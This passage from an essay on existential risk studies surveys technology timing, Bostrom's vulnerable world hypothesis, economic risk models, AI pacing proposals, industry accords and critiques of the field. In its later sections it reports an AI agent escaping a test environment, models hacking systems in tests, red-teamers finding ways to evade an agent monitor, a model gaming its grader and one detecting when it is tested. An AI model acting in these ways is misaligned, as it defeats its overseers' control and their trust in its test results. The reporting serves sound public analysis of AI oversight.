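This works better against viruses and hackers than against an AI system that can outthink its opponents. In a second essay in 2025, Buterin suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. One way would be to build chips that stop working without regular authorisation from several international bodies. Dividing the power among these bodies is meant to prevent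 abuse, but the scheme would still be much more centralised than his air filters.

### Can anyone tell which technologies will protect people?

Cremer and Kemp doubt that researchers can tell which technologies will be dangerous years or decades before anyone builds them. A good example is Bostrom's 2002 paper, which listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. Bostrom accepted that it was dangerous, but thought humanity would have to face that danger eventually and that an early superintelligence could reduce the other risks. Many in the field now consider superintelligence the greatest danger and want it to arrive later.

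Safety research can also have unintended effects. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This made language models better at following instructions and therefore much easier to sell. Similarly, a hardened missile silo protects a country's weapons from attack, but Bostrom observes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that a country with enough of them might be able to destroy its rival's forces in a first strike.

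Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that people can "sometimes" foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. This is most plausible for devices with a narrow purpose. An air filter would be hard to use as a weapon, whereas an AI model with knowledge of biology could help attackers or defenders. The principle can also be useful after a harmful technology has spread, as it has been with clean energy. But governments that subsidised solar panels had decades of measurements showing that emissions were warming the planet, and nobody has comparable evidence about a technology that does not yet exist.

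Speeding up a defence is also much easier than slowing down a threat. A single donor can pay for better sensors without anyone's permission, but delaying dangerous research requires everyone able to do it to cooperate. Following the principle therefore doesn't always require a delay. In the pandemic example, bringing the defences forward by three years would cut the risk from 10% to about 4% even if nobody slowed the dangerous research.

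### The charge of technological determinism

Cremer and Kemp ask why it should be easier to speed up and slow down many linked technologies around the world than to ban the worst ones. They suspect the field has absorbed technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a set course whatever society wants. Bostrom conjectures that if technological development does not stop, people will eventually acquire every important basic capability. Other authors argue that military and economic competition selects for technologies that bring power, so somebody will almost certainly build them.

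Cremer and Kemp reply that powerful technologies have not always been adopted on their merits. Early in the industrial revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines. Factory owners adopted steam because they could put the engines in towns, where many people were desperate for work. Agreements can also restrain a technology. After the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt its enemy's supply lines, a 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed further research.

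Defenders of the field can answer that Bostrom's conjecture is about the very long run and leaves open the timing and order in which technologies are developed. Differential technological development would be pointless if people could influence neither. The argument from competition requires only that countries or companies that hold back lose ground to those that do not, so it can hold even if nothing is inevitable. Consistent with this, the record of past restraint suggests that people find it hardest to give up a decisive advantage.

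This is a good answer to the charge of strict determinism, but it does not address Cremer and Kemp's practical complaint that researchers who assume a ban is hopeless will put little work into designing one that might succeed. Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord's *The Precipice* ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk this century, yet recommends research on making advanced AI safe over efforts to delay or stop it.

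### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Changing the order of inventions may not be enough if there is no defence against one of them. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Once drawn, a ball cannot be put back. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck rather than careful policy.

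Bostrom illustrates the danger with nuclear weapons. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Physicists did not know this when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Governments could try to suppress the knowledge and confiscate glass, but students would work out the method and pieces of glass would remain everywhere, so some people would eventually destroy cities.

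Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, and no world authority can reliably solve problems that require countries to cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

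He describes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Bostrom's label | What goes wrong | His imagined example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | Nuclear forces so exposed that whoever strikes first wins |
| Type 2b | Many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to disaster | Ordinary emissions that warm the planet by 15–20°C |
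| Type 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden, fatal flaw | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

Weapons of mass destruction become harder to control as more people gain the ability to make them. Suppose one person in 10 million would use such a weapon if they could. If only 10,000 specialists can make it, there is about a 1-in-1,000 chance that any of them would use it. If all 8 billion people can, about 800 would. If one attack could kill billions, police who stopped 99% of those 800 attempts would still fail, because eight would succeed.

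Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, reducing the number of people who would want to cause a catastrophe, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and creating effective global governance. He expects little from the first two. Ending invention everywhere would be unrealistic and would sacrifice enormous benefits, but narrower restrictions could help. He suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone instead of selling DNA synthesis machines.

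Preventive policing could stop small groups, and global governance could stop arms races and the build-up of many small harms. Bostrom thinks general protection against a weapon that anyone could make would require real-time surveillance of everyone. In some cases, the surveillance would have to be working before anyone invented the weapon, so governments would need to build it without knowing whether they would ever need it.

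Such a system could itself cause a catastrophe, because a government able to stop every attack in preparation could also stop every attempt to remove it. Cremer and Kemp treat this as an example of response risk, the risk that measures against a catastrophe themselves cause great harm. Fear of nuclear war has already led the United States to keep far more secrets from its citizens and to give the president sole power to order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disasters.

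*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the vulnerable world hypothesis. A commenter defends Bostrom by pointing out that he discusses the dangers of surveillance and global governance. He calls the hypothesis a considerable reason to want both, roughly in proportion to the probability that it is true. Since nobody knows that probability, the reason could be overwhelming or very weak.

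Another difficulty is that Bostrom's definition of devastation starts at the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. Humanity could recover from a disaster of that size, but might never recover from a worldwide dictatorship with perfect surveillance. By the field's own ranking of disasters, total surveillance could therefore be worse than many of the catastrophes it was meant to prevent. The case for it is much stronger if the threat is extinction, and Bostrom's narrower measures mostly avoid the problem.

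### Weighing growth against risk

Economists have tried to work out how much danger is worth accepting for greater prosperity. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford University considers an AI technology that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can choose how many years to use it before switching it off.

Let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* the yearly risk and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year with the technology is worthwhile as long as

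*g* > *δ* × *v*.

The left side is the gain from growth, and the right side is the expected loss from extinction. Jones assumes that *v* starts at 6, meaning that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. With his numbers, society should stop when *v* reaches 10. As people become richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and each extra purchase matters less to them. How quickly it rises depends on how fast extra income loses its value.

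| Welfare gained from each further doubling of income | Years before stopping | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as from the last doubling | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| Half as much | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4.4% |
| A quarter as much | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2.4% |

The technology is equally productive and equally dangerous in every row. Someone who thinks that a doubling of income is always equally good should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, while someone who thinks each doubling is half as good as the last should accept less than one in twenty. On the second assumption, even unlimited income would not justify a risk above one in seven, because money can add only a limited amount of welfare.

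Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also makes them live longer, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra income does. Someone who cared only about their expected years of life would accept a risk of death of up to 50% if AI doubled the time they had left.

The simple version of the model assumes that growth ends permanently when society switches the technology off. If a safer form of the technology could deliver the same growth a few decades later, stopping would only delay that growth, and society should accept much less risk than these figures suggest.

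Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell reach a different conclusion in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), because in their model the danger depends on the stage technology has reached. Faster growth may raise the risk in the short run, but it shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous stage. It also makes people richer sooner, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Under a wide range of conditions, risk rises and then falls, so faster growth brings the safer period closer.

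Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction. If the stage lasts 100 years, the chance of surviving it is 61%. If humanity moves through it twice as fast, the chance rises to 78%. But if haste also doubles the yearly risk, the chance falls back to 61%. Speed also doesn't help if the danger comes from each new invention rather than from the years spent living with it. In that case, reaching each invention sooner would not reduce the total risk, and rushing the handling of each one would increase it a great deal.

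Aschenbrenner and Trammell acknowledge that acceleration can increase total risk if it directly adds to the danger or if governments choose bad policies. Their argument therefore applies better to a lasting danger, such as large nuclear arsenals, than to the creation of the first superintelligent system, where most of the risk may come from a few hurried steps.

### How fast should AI advance?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did so. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The pioneering AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. A month earlier,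 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued for an international ban because they expect any superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone.

Supporters of acceleration reply that slowing AI will cause deaths that it could have prevented, as Andreessen argues in his manifesto. This is true if AI leads to better medicine, but those deaths have to be weighed against the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If a year's delay meant that AI failed to prevent a tenth of those deaths, 6 million people would die who could have been saved. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save, in expectation, 8 million of the 8 billion people alive today, so even a small improvement in safety could justify the delay.

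Bostrom makes a more careful case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people already alive, all of whom will die without some great advance in medicine. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400, someone maximizing their expected years of life would accept any chance of disaster below 97%.

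Delaying superintelligence may still be worthwhile, because the delay may make it safer. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, about 0.75% of people now living would die for each year it was delayed. Waiting is then worthwhile only while each year lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For example, if safety research would cut the risk from 20% to 15% in the first year, then to 12%, 11% and 10.5% in the following years, it would be best to go ahead after three years. Bostrom finds that under many assumptions the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

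This differs sharply from Bostrom's 2003 conclusion that greater safety could justify a delay of millions of years. The difference is almost entirely due to his counting future generations in 2003. The later paper shows what follows from one moral view and is not a retraction, since Bostrom does not claim in it that future people have no moral importance.

The heads of the leading AI companies now argue for a course between halting AI development and proceeding at full speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He therefore wants the industry to slow down enough to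 get safety right.

Amodei is most concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. He proposes a legal waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. The period would be 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily started with 14, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that cites Reuters. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

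The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argued that slowing to 50 would not be enough, because a driver who cannot see the edge needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he writes that Amodei's new offer amounts to slowing to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that self-improvement would run its course within six more generations of models, in which case six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Even the proposed legal wait would add only 12 to 18 months, though that time could be valuable if researchers had a clear plan for using it.

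### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people, as well as how fast it advances. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want humanity to keep control of its own future. They argue that a system far beyond human understanding might escape that control even if developers had aligned it perfectly (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

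*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for limits that could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman want all the leading laboratories to share the limits, so that a cautious company does not fall behind. They say that OpenAI put itself at a real competitive disadvantage in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment.

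Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. This is a marked change from 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, in *Governance of superintelligence*, described it as "inherently part of the technological path we are on" and thought that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might itself fail. A promise never to build something makes sense only if it is possible not to build it, so the new position gives some support to critics of technological determinism. But the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company did not.

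It does suggest a measure, called perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, so an upper limit on capability would be a lower limit on perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss. The score takes little computation and tends to improve smoothly as models grow, which would help companies anticipate when they would reach a limit.

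Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a basis for a limit. It measures a model after the first stage of training, when the model has only learned to predict text. It does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve scientific problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

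Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning. That could make AI more dangerous, because this kind of training made OpenAI's o3 increasingly responsive to its grader in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues. Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Language models have been better than people at predicting the next word for years, including when they were much worse at almost everything else.

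A limit could combine several measures, as Pachocki suggested, including tests of whether a model can do AI research on its own. But the companies would still need a reliable way to show that their safeguards were adequate. METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk from misalignment, so a company might know it had reached a limit without being able to prove that going further was safe.

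## Influence on governments and companies, and the dispute over who decides

Showing that existential risk studies has made humanity safer requires evidence that governments or companies followed its advice, that they would not have done the same anyway, and that their actions lowered the risk. Documents can usually establish only that they followed the advice. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, for example, credits the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with creating a parliamentary group on future generations and with changing international norms on publishing AI research. Anyone can confirm that the group exists, but checking the claim about norms would require knowing what AI researchers would have published without the centre's advice. The university also has an interest in crediting its own staff.

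### General risk management in Washington and at the UN

The field's clearest influence on American law is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. The U.S. Code defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This definition is narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's because it excludes permanent stagnation and dictatorship. Officials can therefore apply it without having to judge which futures are worth having.

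According to the U.S. *Senate Report 117-254*, the original bill would have set up a committee of government agencies. The final law instead told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment. It required a report to Congress within a year and another every ten years. That interval is much better suited to risks from asteroids than to risks from AI, which can change faster.

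The two agencies asked a research centre run by RAND for an assessment. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) examined six dangers and judged how good the evidence was for each.

| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear for regional effects, weaker for global ones |
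| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Severe pandemic | Human behaviour makes one more likely | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for accidents or engineered pathogens |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

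Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising overall and would probably rise further over the next decade, but they could not say how much AI was adding. They list pausing AI development until safety protocols exist as a possible measure. However, they recommend that governments fund research to reduce the uncertainty and draw up plans for a danger once there is adequate evidence about it. For AI, this would mean doing research before making plans, which is sensible if better evidence will arrive before the danger does. They also recommend adapting plans to uncertainties that research cannot resolve, which may be the more useful advice for AI.

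The field clearly influenced this work. The law uses the field's vocabulary, and Willis and colleagues thank RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who published the paper "Reducing the risk of human extinction" in 2007. But an assessment lowers the risk only if agencies act on it.

Researchers in the field have also worked directly with the United Nations. *Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) was written for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and three partners, including the Cambridge centre. It identifies ten geological, biological, technological and social hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe. According to the International Science Council, another partner, these hazards can affect many systems at once and bypass the usual emergency response.

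Lalitha Sundaram and Lara Mani of the Cambridge centre helped write the report, as well as writing the background review that the UN office and the council commissioned to inform it. The report is therefore good evidence that the field has access to the UN, but weaker evidence that UN officials reached the same conclusions independently. In 2024 the UN's member states went a little further by mentioning existential risks in their Pact for the Future, a broad political declaration.

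### AI: from a one-sentence statement to a White House accord

AI policy moved faster. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement. That November, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable.

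The later summits, in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, gave more attention to economic opportunity, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. One lasting product of Bletchley is the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by a large panel of experts led by Bengio. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The panel makes no policy recommendations, so a government can welcome the report without changing its policies.

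In the United States, 15 leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). Biden built on these commitments with an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of a new order on voluntary government review of advanced models because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a later version in June, Fortune (2026) reports.

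On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry.
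- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it states that governments might later write the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves.

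It also gave no dates. Officials and the companies agreed on some in December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor just by signing a contract.

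A company that pays its own auditor has some power over the result. Firms have long paid the accountants who check their books, but those accountants work to detailed standards and can be sued or lose their licences. AI auditors have no comparable standards yet, and the first standards under the accord will be the companies' own.

The accord resembles what safety researchers had been asking for, but recent events may have done more than the researchers' arguments to bring it about. It says that models should not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino notes that it followed disclosures of such incidents by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The effect of the incidents is hard to separate from that of the arguments, because the incidents occurred in tests, many of which companies run in response to researchers' warnings about dangerous capabilities.

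### Outside assessors and a shelved model

Some companies had begun giving outside evaluators internal access before the December deadlines. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

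One assessment has already been followed by a change in practice. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor AI agents inside the company. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to evade the system, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. This is better evidence of influence than a signature on an accord, because outsiders found a specific gap that the company says it has closed.

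OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Giving up a finished product is costly, so this suggests the tests can affect decisions. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that month, the successor showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which makes its test results harder to trust.

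It is even harder to show that such measures have lowered the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the risk was 1% a year and new safeguards halved it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from 90% to 95%, so ten such years would be almost no evidence that the safeguards had worked. Assessors can learn more by measuring the safeguards directly. For instance, they could plant 100 forbidden actions in the records of a company's AI agents and count how many the monitors catch. A rise from 60 to 90 would be an improvement in only one safeguard against one kind of failure, and a capable system might choose actions the assessors had not thought of.

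### Resignations and dismissals

In the autumn of 2026, several safety staff left the leading AI companies and publicly criticised them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

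On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he considered talking to METR part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

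Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages. Either way, the dispute matters to outside assessors, who depend partly on employees to tell them where to look. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. Their departure would remove a safeguard if they can delay an unsafe model, as OpenAI's testers apparently did, but it would help if their presence mainly makes a reckless company look responsible.

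### Who speaks for humanity?

While prime minister, Boris Johnson referred to Ord, and a London think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has carried the field's advice to the British government. Such influence would not reassure Cremer and Kemp, who worry that a small group with unusual values could steer policy for everyone and that its remedies could be dangerous. They reject the defence that its members are only scholars exploring ideas.

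Critics also find a gap in Ord's proposal for deciding humanity's future, which is to reduce existential risk to a very low level and then hold a "Long Reflection" on humanity's potential. People need some idea of that potential before they can tell which risks to reduce, because Ord defines existential risk as a threat to it. Someone who thinks humanity's potential lies in going beyond human biology will see a halt to technology as a danger, while someone who fears technology may see it as a rescue. Ord can reply that people can start by reducing the risk of extinction, which hardly anyone wants.

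Response risk is the most practical part of their case. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use an emergency to reassert their authority. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, which allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. A threat to all of humanity could justify far more. Bostrom, for example, has argued that if a country set out, outside any treaty, to develop robots that could destroy the biosphere, other countries would have to treat the decision as an act of aggression and could be justified in violating its sovereignty.

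Political scientists use the term "securitisation" for moving an issue out of ordinary politics and into national security, where officials can act with more secrecy and less debate. In *Existential security* (2023), Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry apply this idea to the field and warn that treating human survival as a security matter may help those who are already powerful extend their power worldwide while claiming to act for all humanity.

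The American AI task force fits part of this description. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head it. But the accord it oversees gives the government no emergency powers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." So far, the United States has responded to AI with too little public authority to enforce anything, which is close to the opposite of what the critics feared. A disaster could change that quickly, and the critics' warning is most useful before one happens.

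Defenders of the field can also reply that the possibility of misuse does not make a danger less real. If an engineered pandemic could kill billions, keeping quiet about it would leave governments to improvise during a crisis, when the Stomp Reflex is strongest. Researchers could reduce the risk of misuse by pairing any new power they propose with limits, such as an expiry date and court review.

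### Donors, researchers and companies

The field's funding makes it harder for researchers to claim they speak for everyone. Cremer and Kemp point out that its donors sometimes also hold advisory positions. Musk, for instance, sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board. Open Philanthropy paid $55 million to set up a Washington research centre on security and technology, which Matheny led before he moved to RAND. Some donors also have ties to the companies the field studies. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later xAI, Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025.

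Donors from the technology industry have paid for attempts to stop advanced AI as well as for research on building it safely. The Future of Life Institute, which started with Musk's money and ran a $25 million programme on AI safety with Buterin's support, now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Critics might expect such donors to favour research on safe development over attempts to stop it. Cremer and Kemp criticise *The Precipice* for that preference and find it again in *Future Proof*, a report for British policymakers from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. A rich donor's support affects which arguments get staff, conferences and access to politicians, though it does not make those arguments wrong.

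The institute's work in Washington shows how that access can develop. For 18 months it worked with the Federation of American Scientists on how AI changes nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. The project ended with a gala for more than 200 guests, where the organisers gave awards to Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, according to the federation's *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026). Other interest groups, including AI companies, lobby similarly, so the institute's work is more a reason for openness about funding than a sign of impropriety.

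### Citizens' assemblies and wider participation

Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to judge the field's policy proposals before governments adopt them. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lot, and the members hear from experts and discuss the question before voting. Assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures, including laws against the mass destruction of ecosystems. Cremer and Kemp also want the field to recruit people with different backgrounds and values. Progress has been slow. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a think tank, brings in Latin American views, but in 2025 Sundaram and Mani knew of no institution in Asia or Africa that focused explicitly on these risks.

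One argument for participation is that diverse groups make better judgements. Cremer and Kemp cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found conditions under which a diverse group solves problems better than a group of the best individuals. Averages can illustrate the idea. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. Three similar experts say 12, 13 and 14, which average 13. Three people with different backgrounds say 4, 9 and 20. Two of them are further off than any of the experts, but their average is 11 because their errors partly cancel. If all three had learned the same mistaken idea and said 18, 20 and 22, their average would be 20. As in expert surveys, errors cancel only if people make different ones, which can't be assumed when most people know the subject from films. The briefings given to an assembly might correct shared mistakes, but they might also pass on the experts' mistakes.

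Cremer and Kemp also argue that voters would restrain decision-makers. They think it very unlikely that ordinary people would sacrifice a billion lives for a tiny improvement in the chance of a vast future, and they cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and that there is little public support for using nuclear weapons. But their leading example of a dangerous response, the secrecy and presidential launch power that came with nuclear weapons, comes from a democracy. Elections alone did not prevent it, which strengthens the case for letting the public decide particular questions directly.

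Present-day voters cannot speak for future generations either, and a national assembly cannot speak for foreigners, though both groups have a stake in whether humanity survives. The public may also be too cautious, as many critics say it is about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. An assembly is best suited to questions of value that can wait a few months, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster medical progress. The residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced such a question about genetic engineering in 1976. An assembly would be much less useful for deciding whether to shut down a malfunctioning AI system within hours, though it could help decide beforehand who should have that power.

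### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of AI companies say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms such as biased software, false information and loss of privacy. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has called the warnings a diversion by some people who put money into AI companies. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out this "Distraction Argument" in steps. It starts from the premise that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence, and leads companies to steer debate towards the future and politicians to legislate for future systems. If these effects distract from present harms, the argument goes, so does talk of extinction.

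Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the premise. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in generative AI investment, which grew about eightfold to $25.2 billion. Executives also had great influence over tobacco and energy policy while usually playing down the risks. California's governor signed several laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown alongside concern about extinction.

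That last point is weaker than it seems, because coverage can rise and still be lower than it would have been without the competing story. For example, the number of articles about biased software might rise from 100 to 150 a year when it would otherwise have reached 200. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist, since a legislature or a research team has limited time. One of those colleagues, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

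Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout. This is good evidence against the claim that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. The experiments did not test whether years of such coverage change how governments spend money or what parliaments debate.

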